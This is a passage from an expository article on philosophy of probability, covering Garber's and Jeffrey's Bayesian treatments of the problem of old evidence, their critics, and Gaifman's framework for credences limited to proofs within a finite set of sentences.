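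Most Bayesians had treated logical omniscience as a tolerable idealization for a theory about learning from experience. If Garber's diagnosis is right, they can't separate empirical learning from logical learning, since the effect of an astronomical observation on a theory may depend on when somebody finishes a calculation. Garber also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational and ignorance of fact as merely unfortunate. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

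### Why he rejected evolving probability

Garber first considered the evolving probability model, a proposal he found in several papers by I. J. Good. In this model, the agent aims for coherence but need not have reached it yet. When she discovers that h entails e, she sets P(e given h) to 1 and adjusts her other credences to make them as coherent as she can.

This leaves the new credences undetermined. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", so P(e given h) is 0.75. To raise it to 1, she has to make the first two credences equal. She can lower P(h) to 0.3, so that the discovery counts against h; raise P(h and e) to 0.4, so that it counts neither way; or raise both to 0.5, so that it counts for h. The model gives no reason to choose among these. Garber suspected that the right choice depends on how strongly she already believed that h entails e, which the model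 leaves out.

Evolving probability also keeps separate rules for learning from observations and from proofs. A Bayesian could use the looser rule, the one for proofs, in both cases, but then the effects of observations would be undetermined too.

The model fails in the case that prompted the search. If e is old evidence, P(e given h) is already 1. When an agent discovers that general relativity entails the shift of Mercury's perihelion, her credences already meet the new requirement, so she doesn't change them.

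Garber described his solution as very much in the spirit of Hacking's weakened axioms, but he did not adopt them. He objected that a standard of coherence tied to what each person knows has too little mathematical structure, and that it brings the disputed concept of knowledge into the theory. He wanted to keep the axioms at full strength and use conditionalization to update on both proofs and observations. To update on a proof this way, the agent must first have a credence between 0 and 1 in the sentence "h entails e", which the axioms seem to forbid.

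### A language with three basic sentences

Garber's proposal relies on the fact that coherence is relative to a set of possibilities. If a Bayesian wants one language that can state everything science might need, the natural possibilities are the logically consistent descriptions of the world in that language, and a coherent reasoner must then be logically omniscient. But statisticians and decision makers usually use Bayesian methods as a tool for a particular problem, and write down only the few sentences that matter to it.

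Garber builds a local language in the same way. For Einstein's problem, it starts with two sentences:

- h, which states general relativity
- e, which states the observed shift of Mercury's perihelion

A third sentence, h ⊢ e, means that h logically entails e. The language contains these three sentences and every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not".

Within the language, all three basic sentences are atomic, which means that they have no internal structure. The physicist knows what h means, and she uses that knowledge to choose her starting credences and to recognize an observation or a proof when she has one. None of that knowledge enters the probability calculation, which contains only three letters. Each can be true or false, so there are eight possibilities.

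The physicist can have any credence in h ⊢ e and still obey every axiom relative to those eight cases. If she bets against the entailment, she wins in four cases and loses in four, so she has not accepted a sure loss. To keep a bookmaker from using a proof against the agent, Hacking limits what the bookmaker knows, while Garber leaves the contents of h and e out of the language in which they bet.

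The same construction works on a much larger scale. Garber starts with an infinite list of atomic sentences, forms all their compounds, and adds a new atomic sentence A ⊢ B for every pair of compounds A and B. He doesn't allow one ⊢ inside another, so the agent can't express doubt about whether A entails that B entails C.

### One rule for the turnstile

So far h ⊢ e could just as well be a sentence about the weather. Nothing prevents the agent from being certain of h and of h ⊢ e while also being certain that e is false. Garber therefore adds a condition, which he labels (K*):

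P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B).

Garber's condition gives zero weight to every case in which A and A ⊢ B are true and B is false. This excludes one case in the eight-case language. The condition relies on the same inference that Kelly failed to make about the grizzly cub, applied here to sentences with a turnstile.

Garber's first theorem lists consequences of (K*) and the axioms. An agent who is certain of A ⊢ B must be certain of "if A then B", and must give B a credence of 1 given A. She must reject A if she learns either that A ⊢ B and B is false, or that A entails two incompatible sentences. She must accept B if she learns that A and "not A" each entail it. One would expect this of somebody who understands the word "entails".

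It might seem that (K*) would push every entailment sentence back to 0 or 1. The second theorem shows otherwise. There are coherent credences that obey (K*) and give every sentence A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, in which case the value has to be 0. To prove this, Garber starts with credences that are positive for every turnstile-free sentence except the contradictions. For each A that isn't a tautology, he then lets A ⊢ B behave like some sentence incompatible with A, such as "not A". The agent gives no credence to "A and A ⊢ B", so both sides of (K*) are 0 and the condition holds. (He handles tautologies separately.)

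These credences are enough to prove the theorem but are useless to Einstein. They don't allow certainty about any evidence other than tautologies. They also make h ⊢ e incompatible with h, so anyone who had them and discovered the entailment would have to reduce their credence in h to zero.

The third theorem allows for Einstein's case, in which learning that h entails e raises credence in h even though e was already certain. Suppose that h is compatible with e in the language and that e does not truth-functionally entail h. Then, for any credences in h and in h ⊢ e strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many coherent ways to assign the remaining credences so that (K*) holds, e is certain, and P(h given h ⊢ e) is higher than P(h).

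### From 0.4 to 0.75

Garber illustrates the third theorem with an agent whose credence is 0.4 in h, 1 in e and 0.4 in h ⊢ e. The table gives his weights for the eight cases, and its last column shows them after the agent conditionalizes on h ⊢ e.

| h | e | h ⊢ e | Weight before | Weight after learning h ⊢ e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| true | true | false | 0.1 | 0 |
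| false | true | true | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| false | true | false | 0.5 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | false | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | false | 0 | 0 |

The last four cases have no weight because the agent is certain of e. Her credence in h ⊢ e is 0.4 and her credence in "h and h ⊢ e" is 0.3, so when she discovers the entailment, her credence in h becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Her credence in e was 1 throughout, and so was her credence in "if h then e", which is true in all four cases that have weight. It matters to distinguish the conditional from h ⊢ e because she accepted the conditional as soon as she accepted e, so she could not have learned anything from it.

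If she finds out instead that h does not entail e, her credence in h falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Her present credence of 0.4 is the average of her credences after the two possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, so if learning that h entails e would raise her credence in h, learning that it doesn't must lower it.

Discovering the entailment raises P(h) only because the first row has a weight of 0.3. If h and h ⊢ e were independent, that weight would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the discovery would leave P(h) at 0.4. Garber adds 0.14 to the first and fourth rows and subtracts it from the second and third, which leaves P(h) and P(h ⊢ e) unchanged. He could have moved as much as 0.24, in which case the discovery would have made the agent certain of h. Moving weight in the other direction would have made the discovery lower her credence in h, in the extreme case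 to zero. The axioms and (K*) allow all of these assignments. Garber had therefore shown that discovering an entailment can support a theory, and Jeffrey and others then looked for conditions under which it must.

### The tautologies the agent must still know

Garber's agent must be certain of every tautology of her local language, including long ones. Garber answers that this requirement is much weaker than logical omniscience. When a theory entails a piece of evidence, the entailment usually depends on "all" and "some" and on a good deal of mathematics. A local language treats the sentences with that structure as atomic, so the probability axioms don't require her to be certain of the entailment.

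The sudoku solver shows how much the proposal's results depend on which sentences are atomic. The proposal describes her reasoning well if c is a single sentence stating the rules and the clues, and s is the sentence "the corner is a 7". She is certain of c and has credence 0.5 in s. By (K*), her credence in c ⊢ s can be at most 0.5. Once she sees that the clues force a 7, she conditionalizes on c ⊢ s and becomes certain of s.

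But suppose the local language has one atomic sentence for each digit in each cell, 729 in all. The rules and clues are then long compounds made with "and", "or" and "not", and "if the rules and clues are true, the cell contains a 7" is a tautology. The solver is now incoherent unless she is certain of the 7 from the start, even though her reasoning is the same and only the description of the puzzle has changed. Garber's answer works for general relativity, but it doesn't work for puzzles, circuit checking or any other problem whose difficulty lies in the truth-functional logic, unless the reasoner deliberately describes the problem coarsely.

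### True, but is it valid?

The agent may also be certain of "if A then B" while doubting A ⊢ B. Let A be "p and q" and let B be p. The conditional is a tautology, so she must be certain of it. But A ⊢ B is an atomic sentence, so she can give it a credence of 0.5 without violating the axioms.

Garber argues that this is not a contradiction, because a sentence can be true without being valid (true by logic alone). "If A then B" means only that it is not in fact the case that A is true and B false, while A ⊢ B means that logic rules out that combination. The distinction suits the problem of old evidence, where the physicist is certain of "if h then e" because she is certain of e, regardless of what h entails. It suits the "p and q" example less well, since logic is the only reason anyone has for being certain of that conditional.

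To remove the discomfort, Garber offers an optional rule that P(A ⊢ B) = 1 whenever "if A then B" is a tautology formed without turnstiles. He sees no particular reason to adopt it, but it does little harm, because it settles few of the entailments that interest scientists. He warns against extending it to every conditional the agent is certain of. Anyone certain of e would then have to be certain that every hypothesis entails e, and could not later discover that one does.

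More seriously, (K*) allows the physicist to be certain that Einstein's equations entail a formula for planetary orbits, and certain that the formula entails Mercury's shift, while giving a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the equations entail the shift. She repeats Kelly's mistake, but about entailments. Garber knew that (K*) doesn't imply principles that would close such gaps, and he listed several that one could add. He also noted that each addition leaves the agent less freedom and brings her closer to omniscience. A principle about chains of entailments would take her most of the way, for the same reason that requiring only obvious steps does.

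### Does the turnstile mean entailment?

Van Fraassen thinks that Garber has not justified reading ⊢ as "entails". He imagines a stubborn Bayesian who argues that a scientist's confidence in h rose, that rational changes always come from conditionalization, and that the scientist must therefore have conditionalized on something, which we may as well call "h ⊢ e". Nobody would accept this as a solution. Garber's version is better only if h ⊢ e is the claim that h entails e, and (K*) doesn't establish that. If we read A ⊢ B as "A and B", both sides of (K*) become P(A and B), so the condition still holds. Garber had already pointed this out in a note.

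The obvious remedy is a second rule based on conditional proof, the practice of assuming A, deriving B, and concluding that A entails B. Applied to credences, the rule requires the agent to be certain of A ⊢ B if B is certain given A across a suitable range of alternative credences. Van Fraassen objects that no range is suitable. Suppose the range is the credences the agent could reach from her present ones by learning more. Conditionalization never raises a credence of zero, so if she is certain of e now, she is certain of e across the whole range, and the rule would make her certain that every hypothesis entails e. Van Fraassen proves that, with this range, A ⊢ B always has the same credence as "if A then B". In Garber's example, the second and fourth rows would lose their combined weight of 0.6, and h ⊢ e would be certain before anyone had done a calculation.

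A wider range would have to include the credences she might have had without the evidence. Working those out requires the imaginary histories of astronomy that Garber's proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

This argument makes it doubtful that a rule of this kind could define entailment, but Garber may not need one that does. He leaves the meaning of every atomic sentence to the person using the language, so the axioms don't make e a sentence about Mercury either. He could reply that h ⊢ e means entailment because she would accept a proof, and nothing less, as establishing it. The drawback is that her coherence then depends very little on how well she handles entailment.

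Van Fraassen has a stronger objection to the other meanings Garber allows for the turnstile, such as "e is a positive instance of h". A measurement of a gas's pressure, volume and temperature can be a positive instance of a gas law, but the law does not entail that the gas had that pressure. So h could be true and e false, and (K*) has no justification on this reading.

Glymour had agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but objected that plain entailment is the wrong connection. He also thought degrees of belief were a side issue, because scientists who disagree about a theory usually agree about what would be evidence for it. On his account, evidence supports a hypothesis when we can use other parts of a theory to calculate a positive instance of the hypothesis from the data, and the same calculation could have produced a negative one.

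Garber replied that connections of this kind are too easy to find. For almost any equation in physics and any set of data, we can invent an auxiliary assumption that turns those data into values that fit the equation, and all other data into values that don't. Figures from a sociological survey could then support a law of physics. Garber argued that we ignore such connections because, with sensible starting credences, discovering a contrived one hardly changes P(h). This is a fair answer to Glymour, though it relies entirely on the starting credences being sensible. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of Garber's type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that the standard theory has a straightforward solution of its own.

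### What happens before the discovery

Garber's account begins to apply when the agent learns that h entails e. If her credence in h ⊢ e was 0.4, it rises to 1 in one step, whether the proof took a minute or a decade. If the first half of a long calculation has gone well, her credences can't reflect that progress unless the local language includes sentences about the intermediate results. The account also gives no method for finding a proof and doesn't explain why her credence was 0.4 before she found one.

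Garber's theory can, however, calculate how much it is worth to find out whether an entailment holds, as Hacking did for multiplication. If the agent in the example will win a dollar for guessing correctly whether h is true, her chance of winning is 0.6 now and 0.8 once she knows whether h entails e, so finding out is worth 20 cents to her. Because Garber leaves the axioms intact, Good's theorem applies without the adjustments that Hacking's version needs. But to decide whether to start calculating, she would also need to know how long the calculation is likely to take, which Garber's theory does not address.

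Garber also assumes that the agent can add a sentence, such as a new hypothesis, to her language at any time and give it a credence that reflects what she already knows about its relation to the evidence. If a physicist notices that h entails e before she first writes h down, her initial credence in h already includes the support from that entailment. A physicist who notices it a day after writing h down adds that support by conditionalizing on the entailment. Garber's account has no rule requiring the two physicists to end up equally confident in h.

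## When discovering an entailment supports a theory

Garber's physicist raised her credence in general relativity from 0.4 to 0.75 because of the weights she started with. Some other coherent weights would have lowered it. By Bayes' theorem, learning h ⊢ e raises P(h) exactly when the agent considers the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false.

Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives one example in which discovering an entailment supports a theory and one in which it counts against the theory. Newton's theory of gravitation could be expected to explain the tides if it was true, and probably would not if it was false, so discovering that it explained them supported it. But suppose a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light waves as they leave a massive body. That should make us trust the theory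 less, because a theory with a consequence so remote from its subject probably implies everything, as an inconsistent theory does. Any general condition for support therefore has to include Newton's and Einstein's theories and exclude the acupuncture theory.

### What Einstein learned in November 1915

In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells sorts the cases by whether the theory h or the evidence e came first, and by whether h was designed to explain e. If h came first, the discovery of e raised P(h) in the ordinary way, and the only puzzle is why we still call e evidence afterwards. If e came first and somebody designed h to explain it, e itself gives h no support, as Garber had noticed. In Jeffrey's extreme version, the designer joins e to a favourite hypothesis with "and". The case is difficult when e came first, nobody designed h to explain it, and a scientist is only now discovering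 the connection.

Mercury is the standard example of the difficult case, but it fits imperfectly. Einstein had Mercury in mind while he developed his theory, and he finished the theory and the calculation at almost the same time. He wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain the shift of Mercury's perihelion. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 seconds of arc per century, instead of the roughly 43 that astronomers needed to explain. He presented a calculation with the right result on 18 November 1915, a week before he presented his final field equations.

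Someone can hope that a theory will explain e and still be very unsure that it does, so Einstein still had something to learn. Howson holds that Einstein did not use the anomaly in constructing the theory, and reports that the result gave him heart palpitations. Einstein later listed the wrong figure of 18 among his reasons for abandoning the earlier version, so Mercury did play some part in the search. But he could know that one set of equations gave the wrong figure without knowing which set gave the right one.

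### Jeffrey's conditions

Say that h settles e if h entails either e or not-e. In a simplified version that Eells gives, Jeffrey's result has four premises:

1. The agent is certain of e and has some credence in h.
2. Her credences in h ⊢ e and in h ⊢ not-e are both strictly between 0 and 1, and she is certain that h does not entail both.
3. P(h given that h settles e) is at least P(h).
4. She obeys (K*), Garber's condition linking ⊢ to truth.

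The derivation is short. By (K*), if h is true and entails not-e, then e is false. She is certain of e, so she gives no credence to "h and h ⊢ not-e". All her credence in "h, and h settles e" therefore comes from "h and h ⊢ e", and the two have the same probability. To get P(h given that h settles e), we divide that probability by P(h settles e). To get P(h given h ⊢ e), we divide it by P(h ⊢ e), which is smaller because she also has some credence in h ⊢ not-e. So

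P(h given h ⊢ e) > P(h given that h settles e) ≥ P(h).

The first step follows from the logic of the situation, and the second is premise 3. Premise 3 fails in the acupuncture example because learning that the theory has any implication for the red shift would make us doubt the theory.

Jeffrey's own theorem, to which David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore contributed, replaces e and not-e with a set of rival claims about some phenomenon. One of them is true, but the agent needn't know which. Jeffrey suspects that Newton did not know the detailed facts about the tides when he formed his theory, but knew where to find people who did. Newton could hope that his theory implied the truth about the tides, whatever it was. The theorem requires only that he was not already sure that his theory implied nothing false about them, and that learning it implied something about them would not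 have made him more doubtful of it.

### The disputed premise

Premise 3 fails for many reasonable people. The table gives the weights of two physicists who are certain of e. They agree with Garber's agent about h and h ⊢ e but divide the remaining possibilities differently.

| | h entails e | h entails not-e | h entails neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physicist, h true | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| First physicist, h false | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
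| Second physicist, h true | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second physicist, h false | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each has a credence of 0.4 in h and will raise it to 0.75 on learning that h entails e. For the first, P(h given that h settles e) is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so premise 3 holds. For the second, it is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so premise 3 fails. The second physicist is like someone Eells imagines, who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury's orbit but doubts that they will match the observations. A match would greatly impress this person, but Jeffrey's theorem doesn't apply.

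In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman pointed out that premise 3, oddly, can fail when the agent already considers h probable, a result Eells had also derived. Suppose she has no idea which way the calculation will go and gives h ⊢ e and h ⊢ not-e the same credence. Then P(h given that h settles e) is half of P(h given h ⊢ e), and so cannot exceed 0.5. Premise 3 therefore can't hold if her credence in h is already 0.6. In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), Sprenger considers this restriction ad hoc, because old evidence should be able to support probable theories too.

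Sprenger's main objection is that premise 3 confuses whether a theory is worth pursuing with whether it is probable. A theory that makes precise claims about the tides is worth pursuing, and this may be why Newton pursued his. But precise claims give a theory more ways to be wrong, and Karl Popper concluded that theories with more content are less probable. Eells adds that, under premise 3, learning that a theory entails nothing about some phenomenon can never raise our confidence in the theory, and will often lower it.

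These objections have much less force in the case that started the debate. Any serious theory of gravitation, given the Sun's mass and the planets' orbits, yields some rate for Mercury's perihelion, so the physicist can be certain from the start that h settles e. The two sides of premise 3 are then equal, so it holds. Lewis had proved the theorem for this situation before Etchemendy and Normore extended it to cases where the implication comes as a surprise. Earman's limit of 0.5 still applies if the physicist thinks h is equally likely to give the right rate or a wrong one, but the limit is correct here. Since she is certain what the right rate is, she must think there is at least an even chance that h is false.

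The derivation assumes that a wrong result would refute h. But Einstein kept the earlier version of his theory for two years after it gave 18 seconds instead of 43, and he could have blamed unknown matter near the Sun for the rest. The conclusion doesn't need this assumption if the physicist is certain that h settles e. Learning that h gives the right rate then raises P(h) as long as it would leave P(h) higher than learning that h gives the wrong rate would.

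For theories that might not settle e, Earman considered replacing premise 3 with the assumption that P(h given h ⊢ e) is higher than P(h given that h entails neither e nor ¬e). The conclusion then follows immediately, because P(h) is a weighted average of the agent's credences in h under the three possible discoveries. The credence given h ⊢ ¬e is 0, so the credence given h ⊢ e is the highest of the three and must exceed the average. The second physicist meets Earman's condition, because her credence in h is 0.75 given h ⊢ e and 0.5 given that h entails neither. Sprenger objects that the assumption is too close to the conclusion.

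Earman's assumption is also stronger than necessary. Suppose an agent's credence in h would be 0.75 if she learned that h entails e, 0 if she learned that it entails not-e, and 0.8 if she learned that it entails neither, and she gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Her credence in h is 0.31, and discovering that h entails e raises it to 0.75, even though the assumption fails. Eells stated the exact condition that covers such cases and found that, given Jeffrey's other premises, it is equivalent to the conclusion itself. He took this to mean that no general premise will pick out all the discoveries that should support a theory. Whether a discovery does depends on what h and e are about and on what else the scientist believes, as it does for ordinary evidence. This seems right. The acupuncture example also supports it, since we recognize the problem there only because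 we know what acupuncture is.

### What the turnstile has to mean

(K*) is Jeffrey's only premise about the meaning of ⊢, so van Fraassen's complaint that (K*) does not make ⊢ mean entailment also applies to Jeffrey's theorem. Jeffrey observes that the theorem would still hold if h ⊢ e meant only that the agent gives no credence to "h and not e". But on that reading, someone who is certain of e and knows her own credences is already certain of h ⊢ e, so she has nothing left to discover and premise 2 fails.

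Reading ⊢ as provability from mathematics may not help either. Van Fraassen imagines someone who believes that there is a true mathematical theory M, which she may know only as the theory in a certain book. For her, h entails e if h and M together yield e by truth-functional logic. She takes h ⊢ e to be the weakest claim that, added to h and M, yields e, which is "if h and M, then e". She is certain of this claim as soon as she is certain of e, before anyone has calculated anything. To remain in doubt about h ⊢ e, she has to treat it as a claim about the result of the calculation, and nothing in the premises requires this.

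Eells objects instead to premise 2, which requires doubt about the entailment. Garber's agent must be certain of every tautology of her local language, however long, but she may doubt "everything that is F is F" if the language treats it as atomic. She may even see at once that one long sentence follows from another, yet doubt an entailment of the same form between h and e because the language treats h and e as atomic. It is hard to imagine such a person. The Mercury case avoids this problem because, as Garber said, the entailment depends on a good deal of mathematics.

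### From entailment to explanation

Most theories, like the gas law in van Fraassen's example, explain their evidence without entailing all of it. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed a version of Garber's account for such cases. As Howson describes it, they replace h ⊢ e with two sentences, X and Y. X is that h satisfactorily explains e, and Y is that h's nearest competitor does. They do not assume that P(e) is 1 or any other particular value. They use four constraints on X and Y that they consider plausible to derive that learning X raises P(h).

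Four comparisons are enough for a result of this kind. The table gives an agent's credence in h in each of the four possible situations.

| | Competitor explains e | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| h explains e | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| h does not explain e | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both figures in the first row are higher than both figures in the second. Given X, her credence in h is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.8, and without X it is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.4. Learning X therefore raises her credence in h, whatever she thinks of the competitor's chances.

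It is doubtful that credence in general relativity should be higher if both theories explain e (0.5) than if neither does (0.4). In 1915 the competitor was Newton's theory, perhaps with an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit. A physicist who trusted Newton might have seen little reason to replace his theory if it could explain the shift after all, but considered the question open if neither theory could. Her credences might then be 0.3 if both explain the shift and 0.4 if neither does. If she also thought the two theories were likely to succeed or fail together, learning that general relativity explains the shift could lower her credence in it. But by November 1915, decades of searching had failed to find a hidden planet, so the relevant comparison was in the right-hand column, which is much easier to defend.

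Howson objects that the account has a hidden incoherence. If an agent's background information includes the standards for a good explanation, he argues, it already settles whether h explains e. If X is true, it is then equivalent to a logical truth given that information, so she must be certain of it. But Howson assumes that she must be certain of everything her information entails, which Garber and his successors deny.

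Sprenger's solution combines earlier approaches and aims for weaker assumptions. He agrees with Howson that confirmation concerns the credences an agent would have without e, but doubts that Howson's way of specifying them works. Suppose that a physicist who did not know about Mercury would have a credence of 0.4 in h and, independently, 0.5 in X. Her credence in e would be 0.9 if h is true and explains it, and 0.2 in every other case. Taking e into account raises her credence in h to about 0.65. Learning X as well raises it to 0.75, while learning that X is false lowers it to 0.4, where it would have been without e. The support comes from e and X together, and h needn't entail e. One difficulty is that she needs credences from an imaginary history in which nobody had observed Mercury's shift, and Glymour and van Fraassen doubted that such credences exist.

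Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but objects to extending it from entailment to looser kinds of explanation. He argues that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution and Sprenger's solution are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, move further from Garber. On their account, known evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that only that hypothesis can account for the evidence. So support can grow even after everybody knows that h explains e, for example when a rival explanation fails. In the case of Mercury, the failed search for a hidden planet would account for part of the support that the planet's orbit gives to general relativity.

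### Credit for the evidence itself

On Garber's and Jeffrey's accounts, a fact about logic raised confidence in general relativity, namely that the theory entails Mercury's motion. Howson finds this bizarre, since a claim that one sentence entails another is ultimately an arithmetical claim about strings of symbols. Einstein called Mercury's motion itself an important confirmation of his theory, and Howson notes that physicists have almost unanimously agreed. He grants that discovering the entailment caused their confidence to rise, but says this doesn't make the entailment evidence for the theory, since a drug could also raise their confidence.

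Howson's alternative comes from an older tradition, objective Bayesianism, in which P(h given e) measures how plausible evidence e makes theory h relative to stated background information, whether or not anyone already knows e. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on h after e are the odds before it multiplied by P(e given h)/P(e given not-h). If the odds on general relativity start at 1 to 9 and Mercury's shift is 100 times more probable if the theory is true, the odds become 100 to 9, a credence of about 0.92. This explains well why Mercury's shift is good evidence for the theory, but it explains Einstein's change of mind less well, because the calculation uses the fact that h entails e from the beginning. Howson describes a robot that reasons this way when someone tells it about the entailment, but a logically omniscient robot would already know the entailment.

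Eells instead counts e as evidence for h if e raised the agent's credence in h at some point. Whether e is evidence for h then depends on the order in which the agent learned the evidence. In his example, P(h) is 0.5, P(h given e) is 0.7, P(h given f) is 0.9, and P(h given both) is 0.8. An agent who learns e first goes from 0.5 to 0.7, so e is evidence for h. An agent who learns f first goes to 0.9 and then drops to 0.8 on learning e, so e is evidence against h. Both agents end up with the same information and the same credence. Brian Skyrms suggested comparing the credence given all the evidence with the credence given all of it except e. On that comparison, e counts against h for both agents, since 0.8 is less than 0.9. Sprenger adds that Eells's definition does not help with Mercury, because in Garber's account it was h ⊢ e, never e itself, that raised the credence in h.

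David Christensen proposed measuring support by P(h given e) minus P(h given not-e). In the earlier case where P(e) was 0.99 and learning e barely moved a credence of 0.4 in h, this measure gives a support of about 0.404. But in the original case P(e) is exactly 1, so calculating P(h given not-e) requires dividing by zero. The measure therefore fails there unless the agent again uses credences from an imaginary history.

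Glymour avoids these difficulties by denying that support depends on anybody's credences. On his view, as van Fraassen reports it, confirmation is a relation between evidence and hypothesis that depends on how the theory's structure connects it to the evidence. Mercury's orbit therefore supported general relativity as soon as the theory existed, and Einstein's calculation revealed this existing support. This fits the way physicists talk, and it gives the same answer for two agents who learned the same facts in a different order. But it does not explain why Einstein became more confident in November 1915, because the relation holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. Van Fraassen also thinks it was a mistake to define confirmation by changes in credence, but he accepts that such a change of opinion still needs to be explained.

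## Gaifman's proposal to confine proofs to a finite set of sentences

Garber's agent updates on the sentence "h entails e", but many people who are uncertain about mathematics have no use for such a sentence. Someone who wonders whether 2^400 − 593 is prime wants a credence that it is prime, and wants to know what could count as evidence for that. *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), by the logician Haim Gaifman, addresses this problem. Gaifman's agent uses ordinary sentences and ordinary rules of proof, but a proof constrains the agent's credences only if it uses only sentences from a particular finite set.

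*Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) uses the usual idealization. It studies probabilities over languages that contain arithmetic, and every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. In Gaifman's 2004 framework, a truth of arithmetic can have a lower probability, depending on which other sentences the agent is considering.

### Proofs that stay inside S

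The construction starts with a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference and a finite set S of the sentences the agent is considering. A local proof is a proof in which every line belongs to S, so a sentence outside S cannot be a step, even if it would be obvious to someone who thought of it.

Local proofs put the sentences of S in an order. A comes below B if there is a local proof of B from A. If A comes below B and B comes below C, then A comes below C, because writing the second proof after the first gives a proof of C from A whose lines are all in S. Two sentences are locally equivalent if each comes below the other.

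We get the local algebra by treating locally equivalent sentences as one item and keeping the order. Standard probability theory does the same with logically equivalent sentences, which produces a structure where any two items have an "and" and an "or", and each item has a "not". The local algebra usually lacks some of these, since two items have an "and" only if S contains a sentence that joins them.

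Gaifman's conditions on credences refer only to S and its local proofs. In the terms used so far, they amount to the following:

- (I) P(A) is never below 0 or above 1.
- (II) If A has a local proof from the axioms, then P(A) = 1.
- (III) If B has a local proof from A, then P(B) is at least P(A).
- (IV) If S contains A, B and "A or B", and a local proof that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

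Sentences the agent has accepted as certain, such as the clues of a sudoku, can serve as further axioms. Condition (III) implies that locally equivalent sentences get the same credence, but sentences that are logically equivalent but not locally equivalent can get different credences.

Take the sentences "nobody on the list is a spy" and "no spy is on the list". They are logically equivalent, and a careful proof might go through two intermediate sentences:

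1. Nobody on the list is a spy.
2. There isn't anyone who is on the list and is a spy.
3. There isn't anyone who is a spy and is on the list.
4. No spy is on the list.

Suppose each sentence follows from either neighbour by one rule, and no rule leads directly between sentences that are not neighbours. If S contains only sentences 1 and 4, it contains no local proof from either to the other, and the agent may have a credence of 0.7 in sentence 1 and 0.4 in sentence 4. If S also contains sentence 2, the agent's credence in it must be 0.7, but the credence in sentence 4 can stay at 0.4. Once S contains sentence 3 as well, the agent must have the same credence in all four sentences. The conditions do not determine whether this should be 0.7, 0.4 or some other number.

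### Why limiting the length of proofs fails

Gaifman objects to a simpler model of an agent with limited resources, in which the agent is responsible only for short proofs, because implication would no longer be transitive. Suppose the limit is 100 lines, and the shortest proofs of B from A and of C from B take 80 lines each. If the shortest proof of C from A takes 159 lines, then A implies B and B implies C within the limit, but A does not imply C within the limit.

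This makes it impossible to build an algebra. If A counts as equivalent to B, and B to C, but A does not count as equivalent to C, the three cannot be sorted consistently into groups.

The limit also saves the agent little work. Condition (III), applied to the two short proofs, already requires P(C) to be at least P(A), as the 159-line proof would have. As with a rule that demands only obvious steps, short proofs form chains, so an agent with a credence in every sentence has to respect the long proofs too.

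Local proofs also have a maximum length, but this doesn't prevent the agent from joining them. A proof never needs the same line twice, so if S has 100 sentences, no local proof needs more than 100 lines. Joining two proofs might give 200 lines, but at most 100 can be different, and the agent can delete the repeats. The agent can join two proofs at B only if it has B under consideration, so a chain of proofs can't extend outside S.

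### Certain or undefined

Kelly knows p and "if p then q" but has not put them together. Hacking's weakened axioms allow her a credence of 0.5 in q. In Gaifman's framework, her credence in q should be either 1 or undefined. If the finite set S contains q along with the two premises, it contains a three-line local proof of q, so she must be certain of q. If S does not contain q, she has no credence in it.

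This seems right for someone who is asking herself whether she is in danger from the bear. Asking puts the sentence into S, so she can no longer doubt it. The sudoku solver's S contains the clues and "the corner is a 7", but it may not contain the sentences about other cells that a proof would use, so the proposal allows her a credence of 0.5. Gaifman can therefore separate the two cases without saying which steps of reasoning are easy.

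However, if Kelly never asks whether she is in danger, she can walk up to the cub with credences that meet all four conditions. Her mistake was to leave out a question she should have considered, and the conditions apply only to sentences already in S.

The solver can run into the opposite problem. Suppose she has considered the candidates for every cell, so that S now contains every line of some proof that the corner is a 7. The lines are scattered among hundreds of other sentences, and she hasn't seen how they fit together. Condition (II) still requires her to be certain that the corner is a 7. Gaifman assumes that the agent finds every local proof, which makes her omniscient about S. This is reasonable for a small set or a fast computer, but less so for a person working through a large set by hand. A program can mark the axioms in S, then go through S repeatedly and mark whatever follows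 by one rule from marked sentences. With 1,000 sentences it needs at most 1,000 rounds, though each round may involve a million pairs.

### Credences on S or on all its compounds

Gaifman describes two versions of the proposal. In one, the agent has credences only in the sentences in S. In the other, the agent also has credences in every sentence we can build from them with "and", "or" and "not".

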